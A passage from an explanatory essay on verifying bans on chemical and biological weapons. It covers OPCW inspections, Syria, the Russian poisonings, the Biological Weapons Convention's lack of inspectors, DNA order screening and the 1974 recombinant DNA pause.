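The companies worried most about revealing *confidential business information*, such as a catalyst, a production rate or a customer's name, because an international inspector might be from a competitor's country. The solution is *managed access*, under which a plant lets inspectors see enough to answer their question and may hide the rest. Managers can cover instrument displays, shroud equipment and switch off computers. If they keep inspectors out of a room, they must offer another way to show that it contains nothing illegal.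 When inspectors analyse a sample, they can set their instrument to search only for chemicals in the OPCW's library, so that it identifies a nerve agent but not the company's own molecules. The scanner at the Votkinsk missile factory worked on the same principle.

In a routine inspection, the OPCW gives 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant and five days' notice for a Schedule 3 or unlisted one. The managers brief the inspectors and show them around the plant. The inspectors then check the equipment and records against the declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. They have up to four days at a Schedule 2 plant and one day at the others, which are less sensitive.

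This arrangement handles the trade-off between transparency and security better than might be expected for a technology that is so widely used and whose civilian and military uses are so hard to tell apart from outside. It works partly because the secrets are commercial. A company loses money if its recipe leaks, which is less serious than the war a country may lose if the layout of a missile base is revealed. The inspectors' question is also narrow, and a chemical test can often answer it.

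### How much the inspectors see

Inspectors visited 200 industrial sites in 2024. They recorded no formal "uncertainties", but 11 visits left issues needing further attention, and after 108 visits the inspectors recommended adding information to the declarations. Only six visits included sampling and analysis, while the rest relied on what inspectors could see and read.

An average plant in the least sensitive category can expect a visit about once every 32 years (4,441 ÷ 137). If every such plant were equally likely to be selected, each would have about a 27% chance of at least one visit in ten years (1 − (1 − 137/4,441)¹⁰). In practice the chances vary, because the OPCW gives some plants more weight and is less likely to choose one it has already inspected under another category. Before the pandemic, it carried out 241 industry inspections a year. The revised budget for 2027 returns to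 that number, according to the *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* from Britain's Department for Energy Security & Net Zero (November 2026). Even if all 41 additional visits went to the least sensitive plants, the average gap would be about 25 years.

Inspections are too infrequent to catch a manager who makes a batch of nerve agent and then cleans up, and they would do little to hinder a government that used a secret military site. They do make it riskier to turn a declared commercial plant into a permanent weapons factory, because employees would have to keep up the deception for years and inspectors could arrive with five days' notice.

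The OPCW had a more complete view of the declared weapons, because its inspectors watched their destruction. Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, of which Russia had about 40,000 and the United States about 28,000. One of the eight, widely understood to be South Korea, asked the OPCW not to name it. Members also declared 97 former production plants, destroying 74 and converting the other 23 to permitted uses.

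Destroying the weapons took far longer than the negotiators had planned. The original deadline was 2007, with a possible extension to 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, when it destroyed the last declared stock in the world. By the standard of Downs and his colleagues this was deep cooperation, since governments spent billions to get rid of weapons they had. But some of the destruction would have happened anyway, because in 1985 Congress had already ordered the American army to destroy its older chemical weapons, which the army planned to replace with new ones.

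### Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin struck the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. The American government put the dead at more than 1,400. After the United States threatened air strikes, it agreed with Russia that Syria would join the Convention and give up its weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 26 locations. Disarmament then moved unusually fast. Ships had taken the chemicals out of the country by June 2014, in the middle of a civil war, and other states destroyed them.

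But Syria had not declared everything. From 2014, the OPCW's assessment team raised 26 issues about the declaration, and by the end of 2024 it had resolved seven. Syria amended its declaration 20 times, adding a production plant, four research facilities and work on six agents that it had left out. The OPCW repeatedly told its members that the declaration was neither accurate nor complete.

The attacks also continued, with Syrian helicopters dropping chlorine on rebel-held towns from 2014. EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Current challenges posed by chemical weapons* points out that a regime that has lost its sarin and mustard gas can still turn to industrial chemicals. No inspectorate could have removed all of Syria's chlorine, because waterworks use it to treat water. But an OPCW team later blamed Syrian forces for two sarin attacks on Ltamenah in March 2017. *Syria escalates non-cooperation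 over chemical weapons* (2021) concludes that Syria had either hidden some of its sarin or made more.

At first the OPCW could establish whether an attack had taken place but not who was responsible. A joint team with the United Nations named Syria in several cases, until Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in November 2017. In June 2018, OPCW members voted to let the organisation identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria. Russia could not veto this decision, which needed only a two-thirds majority of those voting. The team created to do this reported on Ltamenah in April 2020. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, this was the first time the OPCW's staff had formally charged a member with using chemical weapons.

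The investigators' findings against the Assad government are more credible because they did not blame it for every attack. In 2024 they attributed a 2015 mustard gas attack to Islamic State, and a separate fact-finding mission reported that it had too little evidence to decide whether three other alleged attacks had involved toxic chemicals.

The OPCW's members punished Syria mildly, suspending its voting rights in 2021, a sanction they had never used before. The United States, Britain and France had already acted outside the OPCW, bombing Syrian chemical weapons sites a week after a chlorine attack on Douma in April 2018. The attack killed about 43 people and injured more than 500, according to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020).

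President Bashar al-Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024, and the new government opened the country to inspectors. By January 2026 they had visited 23 sites, and they suspected that more than 100 sites beyond the 26 declared ones had played some part in Assad's chemical weapons programme, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Experts who had worked for the programme told the OPCW about one location that still held undeclared items (OPCW, 2026).

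In May 2026 the OPCW announced that it had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets in Syria. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that some of the rockets resembled those used at Ghouta. In July the organisation restored Syria's vote, which *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (WTOP News, 2026) describes as a reward for the new government's cooperation. In August its inspectors verified the destruction of 42 chemical munitions, and in early November they found equipment that may have served to make or use such weapons.

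The discoveries show that the OPCW was right to distrust Syria's declaration for a decade, but also that it could do little about its suspicions. Inspectors had enough evidence to know that something was missing, but they found the weapons only after the government that had hidden them fell.

Much of the search remains to be done, and the OPCW is running short of money, mainly because the United States has paid its dues late. The OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, warned in October 2026 that the organization might have to cut back core work, including in Syria, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* reports.

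### Poisonings and tear gas

In September 2017 the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed all its declared chemical weapons. Less than six months later, someone tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in the English city of Salisbury with a nerve agent of the Novichok family. Britain blames Russian operatives. Skripal survived, but Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection to him, died after contact with the poison. In 2020 a Novichok agent nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Britain now says that epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog, very probably caused his death in a Russian prison in 2024. Russia denies all these charges.

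Novichok agents were not on the schedules at the time of the Salisbury attack. Members added them to Schedule 1 in 2019, but the general purpose criterion had always covered them. Inspecting industrial plants can do almost nothing to prevent such a murder, because an assassin needs so little poison. Laboratories can identify the substance afterwards, and governments have to decide how to respond.

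The accusations in Ukraine involve many more attacks, mostly with less deadly substances. Ukraine says Russia has used munitions with tear gas and other toxic chemicals more than 14,000 times since 2022, and that soldiers needed medical care in 3,000 cases. Outside investigators have checked only a few of these incidents. According to a Dutch intelligence finding in IDSA's *Chemical and Biological News* (2025), Russian drones drop these munitions into trenches to drive soldiers into the open, where artillery or other drones can kill them. Tear gas used this way is a military weapon even if it kills nobody directly.

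The Dutch also reported that Russia was using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War that farmers still use to fumigate soil. The United States had made the same accusation in 2024. The OPCW's published findings from Ukraine concern tear gas and similar riot control agents, so the evidence for chloropicrin still comes mainly from intelligence services.

The best-documented attack took place near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024. OPCW experts collected a grenade shell and two soil samples from Ukrainian officials and checked that the chain of custody was unbroken. Two laboratories working separately found CS, a tear gas. Chemistry World's *OPCW confirms Russia likely used riot control agent CS gas in Ukraine* went beyond this evidence, because the laboratory results did not establish which army dropped the gas.

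Ukraine filled that gap with its own investigation, which it gave to OPCW members in November 2026. *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026) reports that the investigators used a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel that appears to show the grenade falling from a drone. They also traced such grenades to a Russian state-owned factory and from there to an army arsenal, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*. The OPCW confirmed that Ukraine had followed its procedures but did not itself say who was responsible. Russia denies using banned munitions and accuses Ukraine of using them.

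Russia has faced diplomatic consequences. In November 2026 it failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, receiving 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to Interfax-Ukraine. The number of alleged attacks has kept rising despite this.

### The inspection that nobody has requested

The negotiators knew that a state that cheated would not declare its weapons factory, so they gave every member the right to demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The accused state may not refuse. The 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members, or 31, vote against it within 12 hours. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. It may then negotiate over what they can see, but it must let them into the site within 108 hours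 of their arrival.

Few treaties give inspectors such strong rights on paper. Yet no member asked for a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 27 years, and no government has announced a request since. For years the United States accused Iran of running a secret programme but did not request an inspection. It still suspects Iran, as do Israel and several Western allies, according to FDD's *Countering Iran’s Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (2026), a memo by a Washington group that favours pressure on Iran.

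The accuser has a lot to lose. It must name a place to inspect, which may reveal how it learned of the suspected violation. This can expose intelligence sources, since much of the evidence that the U.S. State Department (2024) uses to judge other members' compliance comes from intelligence. The accused state has about five days to clean up the site, and if inspectors then find nothing, it will claim they have cleared it. It can demand an inspection of the accuser in return.

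Greengarden thinks the United States should have requested a challenge inspection after Douma instead of bombing. That would have tested the right to request one in a high-stakes case, but the OPCW was already sending a mission there to collect evidence. Waiting has made a first request harder, because governments will now treat it as an extraordinary accusation. Masterson (2021) urges members to set a precedent. This would have been easier in the 1990s, when they could have started with a minor dispute between friendly countries.

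A challenge inspection would do little to answer the main question in Ukraine, which is who dropped tear gas grenades on soldiers. Russia may lawfully make the grenades for its police, so inspectors could find a warehouse full of them and still not prove a breach. In November 2026, 34 countries and the European Union asked for the OPCW to identify those responsible, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*. The organisation's staff cannot open such an investigation by themselves. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) placed responsibility for acting on credible allegations with the member states.

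### Were the weapons worth keeping?

Perhaps the ban owes little to its inspectors, because governments were giving up weapons they no longer wanted. Gas drifts with the wind, and soldiers with masks and protective suits can fight through it, though slowly. A country with nuclear weapons has a far more frightening deterrent. Until 1991 the United States insisted on the right to retaliate with gas, and wanted to keep 2% of its stock until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined the ban. President George H. W. Bush dropped both demands that May, a few months after American forces had defeated a chemically armed Iraq without using gas themselves.

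This is good evidence about the United States in 1991, but it fits less well with the previous decades, when the superpowers kept some 68,000 tonnes of chemical weapons between them. The National Defense University, an American military college, says chemical weapons were harder to negotiate away than biological ones because they were more widespread and had a larger place in war plans. It attributes the agreement largely to the friendlier international climate after the Cold War.

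The usefulness of a chemical weapon also depends on the target, which the claim leaves out. Gas achieves little against a well-equipped army that can retaliate. Iraq found it useful against poorly protected Iranian infantry, and Assad used it to terrify civilians in towns he could not easily capture. Russia seems to find even tear gas useful against men in trenches. Low military value therefore helps explain why the United States and Russia were willing to destroy their stocks, but not why weaker or more desperate governments would do the same.

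Even powers willing to give up chemical weapons needed inspectors, because a military that sees little use for gas may still hesitate to destroy its own stock while a rival keeps 40,000 tonnes. The OPCW could show each side that the other's declared stock was shrinking, which biological weapons negotiators could not do without an inspectorate. It could not give the same assurance about undeclared stocks, which in Syria were enough to fill dozens of bombs and rockets.

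## Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

Governments banned biological weapons, which do harm through disease or toxins from living things, two decades before they agreed to ban chemical ones. They could act so early partly because they did not try to agree on inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). The Soviet Union, one of the three countries chosen to keep the treaty's official documents, violated it on a huge scale.

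### Why Nixon gave them up

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and limit its research to defence, without waiting for any other country to promise the same. Three months later he extended the policy to toxins.

Nixon's government had just finished its first full review of germ weapons in many years. Many officials doubted that the weapons were much use in war, because they take days to work, depend on the weather and might infect friendly troops. The United States also had other ways to deter an attack. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that the country would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The decision was popular too. Thousands of sheep had died near an army test site in Utah in 1968, apparently from nerve gas, and critics were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Giving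 up germ weapons let Nixon answer some of this criticism while keeping most of the chemical arsenal.

But large American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that biological weapons could work over wide areas. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who lobbied the White House, thought this was a reason to give them up. He argued that a cheap weapon of mass destruction would help poorer countries far more than the United States, which already had thousands of nuclear warheads and so had no interest in showing that such a weapon worked. On this argument, renouncing biological weapons was a form of nonproliferation as well as disarmament.

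### What the Convention forbids and lacks

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968 and admitted that nobody could yet verify compliance with one. The Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical weapons at the same time but dropped this demand in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Since the United States had already given up its biological weapons, its negotiators had less reason to insist on inspections.

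Members promise never to develop, make, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that peaceful purposes do not justify, or weapons designed to deliver them. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that this general purpose criterion, which the chemical treaty later used too, covers pathogens that nobody has discovered yet. NewsNation's *Trump announces AI project to enforce bioweapons rules* (2025) includes use among the acts the Convention prohibits. The Convention's main article does not mention use, which the Geneva Protocol had already banned, but members agreed in 1996 that the Convention forbids it too.

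The Convention does not say how much of an agent a laboratory may keep for work such as vaccine development. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council. No government complained to the Council until October 2022, when Russia accused the United States of military biological work in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

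The table compares the Convention with its chemical counterpart.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Took effect | 1975 | 1997 |
| Members | 189 | 193 |
| Permanent staff | 4 | About 500 |
| Reports on relevant sites | Yearly since 1987, but only about half the members send them | Compulsory |
| Industrial inspections in 2024 | None | 200 |
| Remedy for a suspicious member | Consultation, or a complaint to the Security Council | Challenge inspection |

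The four staff members organise meetings and collect the yearly reports, which they have no power to check. In February 2026, negotiators agreed to expand this unit's role but left the number of new staff blank in the text, according to CBW Events (2026).

### Why inspectors would struggle

A factory that grows microbes for vaccines needs much the same equipment as one that grows them for weapons. An observer therefore cannot immediately tell legitimate research from a secret weapons programme (Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*). Fluegel reports that some experts increasingly think true verification may be impossible.

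Accounting for quantities of material would not help much either. Nuclear inspectors can look for 8 kg of missing plutonium because plutonium does not reproduce. A population of microbes that doubles every hour grows about a millionfold in 20 hours. A government could therefore destroy all but one small tube of its stock before an inspection, keep that tube in a freezer and regrow the rest afterwards.

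Defensive research is also hard to distinguish from weapons work, because scientists who design vaccines, masks or detectors have to study what an attacker might do. In September 2001, The New York Times reported that the Central Intelligence Agency had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts. American officials said both projects were defensive and lawful. They may well have been, but foreign inspectors who found the same things in a Russian laboratory would probably not have believed the same explanation from Moscow.

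False alarms are therefore a serious problem. Suppose a country has 1,000 sites with suitable equipment, and two of them secretly make weapons. If inspectors find something suspicious at 90% of the weapons sites and 5% of the innocent ones, they will suspect about 52 sites, of which about 50 are innocent.

Inspectors can sometimes overcome these difficulties if they have enough access. In Iraq after the Gulf War, inspectors with wide powers discovered that the country had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow microbes in 1988 alone, although its hospitals needed only about 200 kilograms a year. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had made biological agents. Getting to that point took the inspectors four years, even though Iraq was a defeated country under sanctions.

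### Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk accident

Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons programme as they joined the ban. In the early 1970s they set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and other medicines. It did make them, but many of its institutes also developed weapons for the defence ministry. Some of its factories were ready to produce tonnes of biological agents if war came.

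Estimates of Biopreparat's size range from about 18 to more than 40 sites, and from about 30,000 to 40,000 staff. For the whole programme, which also included laboratories under the military and the agriculture ministry, estimates reach 60,000 people or more. Staff estimates depend on who is counted, since many employees did ordinary medical work and some knew nothing about the weapons.

Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior Biopreparat scientist, said his colleagues had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Nixon's decision was genuine, but the Convention gave Moscow no way to confirm that. Inspections might have removed this excuse, though a government that wanted the weapons for other reasons would probably have found another.

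On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1980 the American government accused the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention but could not prove it, and some outside scientists, including Matthew Meselson, thought the Soviet explanation plausible.

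After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson took a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. The secret police had removed the hospital records, but two local pathologists had kept notes and tissue samples, which indicated that the victims had breathed in the spores. The team asked survivors and relatives where each victim had been during the day in early April, and mapped the locations. Nearly all the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running from the laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Farm animals had died in villages farther along the same line, up to 50 km away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown along that line on 2 April.

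Meat would have made people ill wherever they ate it, so the map was very hard to reconcile with the official story. The team published its results in *Science* in 1994, after President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the military was responsible. It took fifteen years after the accident, and the fall of the Soviet government, to settle the question.

### Defectors and the visits to Russia

Western governments learned the extent of the programme from people who had run it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. Alibekov, Biopreparat's first deputy director, left for the United States in 1992 and later wrote about the programme under the name Ken Alibek.

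Pasechnik's account led the American and British governments to privately press Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four Biopreparat sites. The Soviet hosts had cleaned up the sites and wasted much of the team's time. At one institute, an employee mentioned work that his superiors then denied. That December, Soviet officials, including Alibekov, toured American sites in return. Alibekov later said the dilapidated buildings convinced him that the American programme had ended. His visit was easier to interpret than the one to Russia because the Americans had little to hide.

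In September 1992, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed that each could visit the others' non-military biological sites at any time, and that visits to military sites would follow. American and British experts visited several Russian sites in 1993 and 1994. The Russians asked to see plants belonging to the American drug company Pfizer, among others. The three governments failed to agree on rules for military laboratories, and the arrangement had ended by about 1996.

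Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories to visitors, although evidence was most likely to be there. The US State Department says Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies. The visits that did take place made American drug companies more hostile to inspections, because Pfizer had admitted foreign officials to help settle a dispute between governments and gained nothing from it.

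### The protocol that Washington rejected

In 1992 and 1993, a group of government experts studied whether anyone could verify compliance with the Convention. They examined 21 possible measures, such as satellite observation, declarations, interviews and on-site sampling. They concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that some combinations could make it easier to distinguish permitted from forbidden work. Members then began talks on a legally binding protocol in 1995.

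By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required members to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories. A new organisation would have visited some of these sites at random, and a member could have asked it to investigate a suspected violation.

The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would not increase confidence that members were complying and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. The first objection was partly valid, because random visits to declared sites would probably have missed a secret military laboratory. However, Biopreparat had many official, civilian sites, and regular visits would have made it riskier to hide weapons work there, much as they do in the chemical industry. American chemical companies had lobbied for the chemical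 weapons treaty, but drug companies mostly opposed intrusive visits. They could lose the benefit of years of research if a microbial strain or production method were stolen.

Politics mattered too. President George W. Bush, six months into his term, was also turning away from the Kyoto climate agreement and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The protocol talks never resumed.

### The working group and the AI proposal

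Members took up verification again in December 2022, when their review conference created a working group to strengthen the Convention. The American government called the decision a step forward in a statement carried by EIN Presswire (*The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*). The group, which decides by consensus, did not finish by the end of 2025 as it had hoped.

In September 2025, President Trump unexpectedly told the United Nations General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. Fluegel saw a political opening, since the United States had resisted such ideas for more than two decades, and Russia quickly called the proposal "brilliant". But he reported that no expert expected AI to solve the verification problem on its own.

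The American government has published little to support the idea. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) found no official paper explaining the speech and no working paper at the December meetings. Officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva instead. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as a topic. The main speaker, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno, suggested using AI to complete the yearly reports, flag worrying research and improve screening of DNA orders. He mentioned verification in his last paragraph but did not connect it to AI. The members' annual meeting lasted only that day because Russia had blocked its agenda.

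AI could probably help analysts sort scientific papers and trade records to choose which sites to investigate. Suppose it cut the share of innocent sites that look suspicious in the earlier example from 5% to 1%. Analysts would still suspect about ten innocent sites for every two weapons sites. Somebody would have to visit the sites to tell them apart, and the Convention gives nobody the right to do that.

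Negotiators made more progress on ordinary treaty text in 2026. By the end of the August session, they had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the working group's draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But the agreed passages count only if members accept the whole report, and the remaining passages include the oldest disputes, such as the one over export controls. Importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals to sell them biological goods, while exporters such as the members of the Australia Group want to keep those decisions to themselves.

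Verification is also in dispute. Even if countries adopt the draft, they would still have to discuss verification in another working group after the 2027 review conference. In February the United States proposed limiting those talks to the bans on possessing weapons. Other countries wanted to cover more of the Convention, including its promise of peaceful cooperation. In August the American delegation questioned the words "legally-binding", making Trump's promise of enforcement harder to interpret. Iran and Russia have also objected to parts of the draft.

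*Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from NTI, a Washington group that works on nuclear and biological threats, noted after the August session that negotiators had five working days left. The United Nations has scheduled them for 7 to 11 December 2026 (*Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session*, 2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that the whole process "risks imploding" without an agreement.

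### Doubtful weapons and difficult laboratory work

Biological weapons have not spread widely, although almost nobody was checking. CBW Events gives the Convention much of the credit. The Convention probably did strengthen the taboo, since no government today admits to having such weapons. But South Africa, a member since 1975, ran a small secret programme in the 1980s, so membership alone does not explain why other countries held back.

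Nixon's officials doubted the military value of biological weapons, and such doubts explain some of the restraint. Commanders also cannot easily test these weapons. These drawbacks matter less to a government planning to attack distant cities, or to terrorists who do not care whom they infect. The Soviet Union spent heavily on biological weapons even though it had excellent nuclear ones.

A second obstacle is *tacit knowledge*, the skill that people acquire by doing a task and cannot fully write down. Scientists encounter it when they cannot get a published experiment to work in their own laboratory. The Soviet programme had this problem despite state money and secret manuals. When it moved production of one weapon to a new plant in Kazakhstan, it also had to send experienced staff, and the work took years.

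Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, had much less experience, though it had plenty of money and a member trained in virology. Between 1990 and 1995 its followers repeatedly tried to make and spread biological agents, but no known victim fell ill. In 1993 they sprayed a liquid from the roof of their building in Tokyo for several days, and the neighbours complained about the smell. Scientists later analysed a sample and found a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. By contrast, the sect's attack on the Tokyo underground in March 1995 with sarin, a chemical weapon, killed 13 people and injured thousands.

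Richard Danzig, a former American navy secretary, and his colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of Aum Shinrikyo for a 2011 study. They concluded that the sect had found chemical weapons easier to make than biological ones, and that its biologists lacked practical skill. Bad management also contributed, because the sect's leader believed his own prophecies and judged laboratory results poorly, so a better-run group might have got further.

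Other attacks show the limits of this protection. In 1984, followers of another sect made 751 people ill in Oregon by contaminating restaurant salad bars, which took little skill. In 2001, anthrax letters killed five people in the United States. The FBI blamed a scientist at the army's biological defence laboratory, though a later review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the skill that Aum lacked.

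AI may now make some of that skill easier to acquire. UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026), citing The Washington Post, reports concern that new models could help someone with relatively little experience carry out an attack, but also that experts still see a significant barrier between digital tools and real biology. Aum's failures give some support to both views. Good advice might have corrected a few of its mistakes, but someone would still have had to do the practical work.

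### DNA orders as a partial chokepoint

Biologists rarely make long pieces of DNA themselves. They send a sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it to them. Someone who cannot obtain a dangerous virus might therefore try to order its genetic material. In 2006 The Guardian had a company send a short piece of smallpox DNA to a private address in London. The piece was harmless by itself, but its delivery showed that nobody had checked the order.

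Many companies that sell synthetic DNA now screen orders. Software compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and a specialist examines any match. The company also checks who the customer is and why they want the DNA. The main industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, began in 2009 and says its members have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. Membership is voluntary, and firms that screen take on an expense that cheaper competitors can avoid.

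A determined buyer needs only one seller. Suppose four in five companies screen their orders and stop every dangerous one. A buyer who tries five companies at random still has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of reaching one that does not screen. Real screening is less reliable than in this example. In a test the FBI had approved, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered pieces of a dangerous virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent them. Refusals would be more useful if companies told one another about them, as nuclear exporters do.

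American rules on screening DNA orders apply mainly to scientists who receive public money. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces them from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a condition of federal funding. A framework issued in April 2024 required laboratories with federal life-science grants to buy DNA only from suppliers that followed its rules, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* page from ASPR, the government's health-preparedness office. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. The new policy also covers only federally funded research, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* NTI wants Congress to extend screening to everyone else and says the text for a law already exists.

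The technical standard is changing as well. Software that looks for resemblance to known dangerous sequences can miss an unfamiliar one that does the same harm. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins could get past screening programs, and that updated programs caught most but not all of them. From 13 October 2026, the American standard was due to cover sequences that are dangerous because of what they do. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported eleven days before that date that the government had not issued the promised guidance. Judging a sequence by its function is harder than checking it against a list, because biologists often do not know what an unfamiliar sequence will do.

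The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would require companies to screen orders and verify who their customers are and why they need the products, according to IQVIA's *The EU's Biotech Act proposal* (2026). The Council of the EU's copy of the proposal describes current national rules as divergent or absent. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024. Hopkins, in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026), thinks American rules could spread without a treaty because foreign companies would follow them to keep their American customers. This could work for large exporters, but a small company with only domestic customers would have little reason to comply.

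*Benchtop synthesisers* could also weaken the chokepoint, because a laboratory that owns one can make DNA without ordering it from an outside company. Most of these machines produce only short pieces, which take skill to join, but they are improving. The 2024 American framework therefore covered their makers as well as DNA suppliers, and the Australia Group's export lists include some models.

The manufacturer of a DNA synthesizer can check the first buyer and design the machine to send each sequence for screening before synthesis starts. It has less control if the owner resells the machine or tampers with the software. Some machines need chemical cartridges from their manufacturer, which could stop supplying an owner who refuses the checks. The manufacturer would lose that control too if the machine worked offline and accepted chemicals from any supplier.

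## Recombinant DNA and mirror life: pauses called by scientists

Recombinant DNA is made by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1974, some of the biologists who had developed the technique asked everyone, themselves included, to stop using it for certain experiments. In 2024, another group of biologists asked their colleagues not to build mirror life, meaning organisms made from mirror-image molecules. Neither group had a treaty, inspectors or any legal power to enforce its request.

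### The Berg letter

The worry in 1974 centred on *Escherichia coli*, the bacterium that most molecular biologists worked with. Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* suggests that it was the best-understood species in the world. But strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to give *E. coli* DNA from a monkey virus that could cause tumours in hamsters. He put off the experiment after other scientists objected.

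Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer, at the University of California, San Francisco, then made the technique much easier. They spliced foreign DNA into a *plasmid*, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. Other laboratories soon asked for plasmids. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some were planning the kind of tumour-virus experiment Berg had given up, and he was "really shocked".

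In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to *Science*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or similar DNA that copies itself. They asked researchers only to think carefully before putting ordinary animal DNA into bacteria. The eleven signers, who included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines. They called for an international meeting early the next year and admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

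Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories, so no one can be sure that everyone complied. But an academic who broke the pause would have gained little, because credit comes from publishing, and publishing would have revealed the breach. Cohen could also ask what people wanted his plasmids for before he sent them. This gave him some control over the supply, but not for long, because anyone who received a plasmid could grow more and pass them on.

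### Matching containment to risk

In February 1975, about 150 scientists from many countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end the pause. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that the scientists agreed most of the work could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. The precautions would be strict at first and change as evidence came in.

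| Level of risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates fine droplets | DNA from cold-blooded animals |
| Moderate | Gloves, low air pressure to keep germs in, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory | DNA from animal viruses, mammals or birds |
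| High | Airlocks, showers, treatment of waste and exhaust air, bacteria that tests show can be confined | New antibiotic resistance in the most virulent human pathogens |
| Too high for now | None considered adequate | DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, toxin genes, more than 10 litres of culture making a harmful product |

The general pause had therefore lasted about seven months. Scientists with the required laboratory and bacteria could now do much of the work the Berg letter had deferred, including experiments with animal viruses, but they still could not work with toxin genes.

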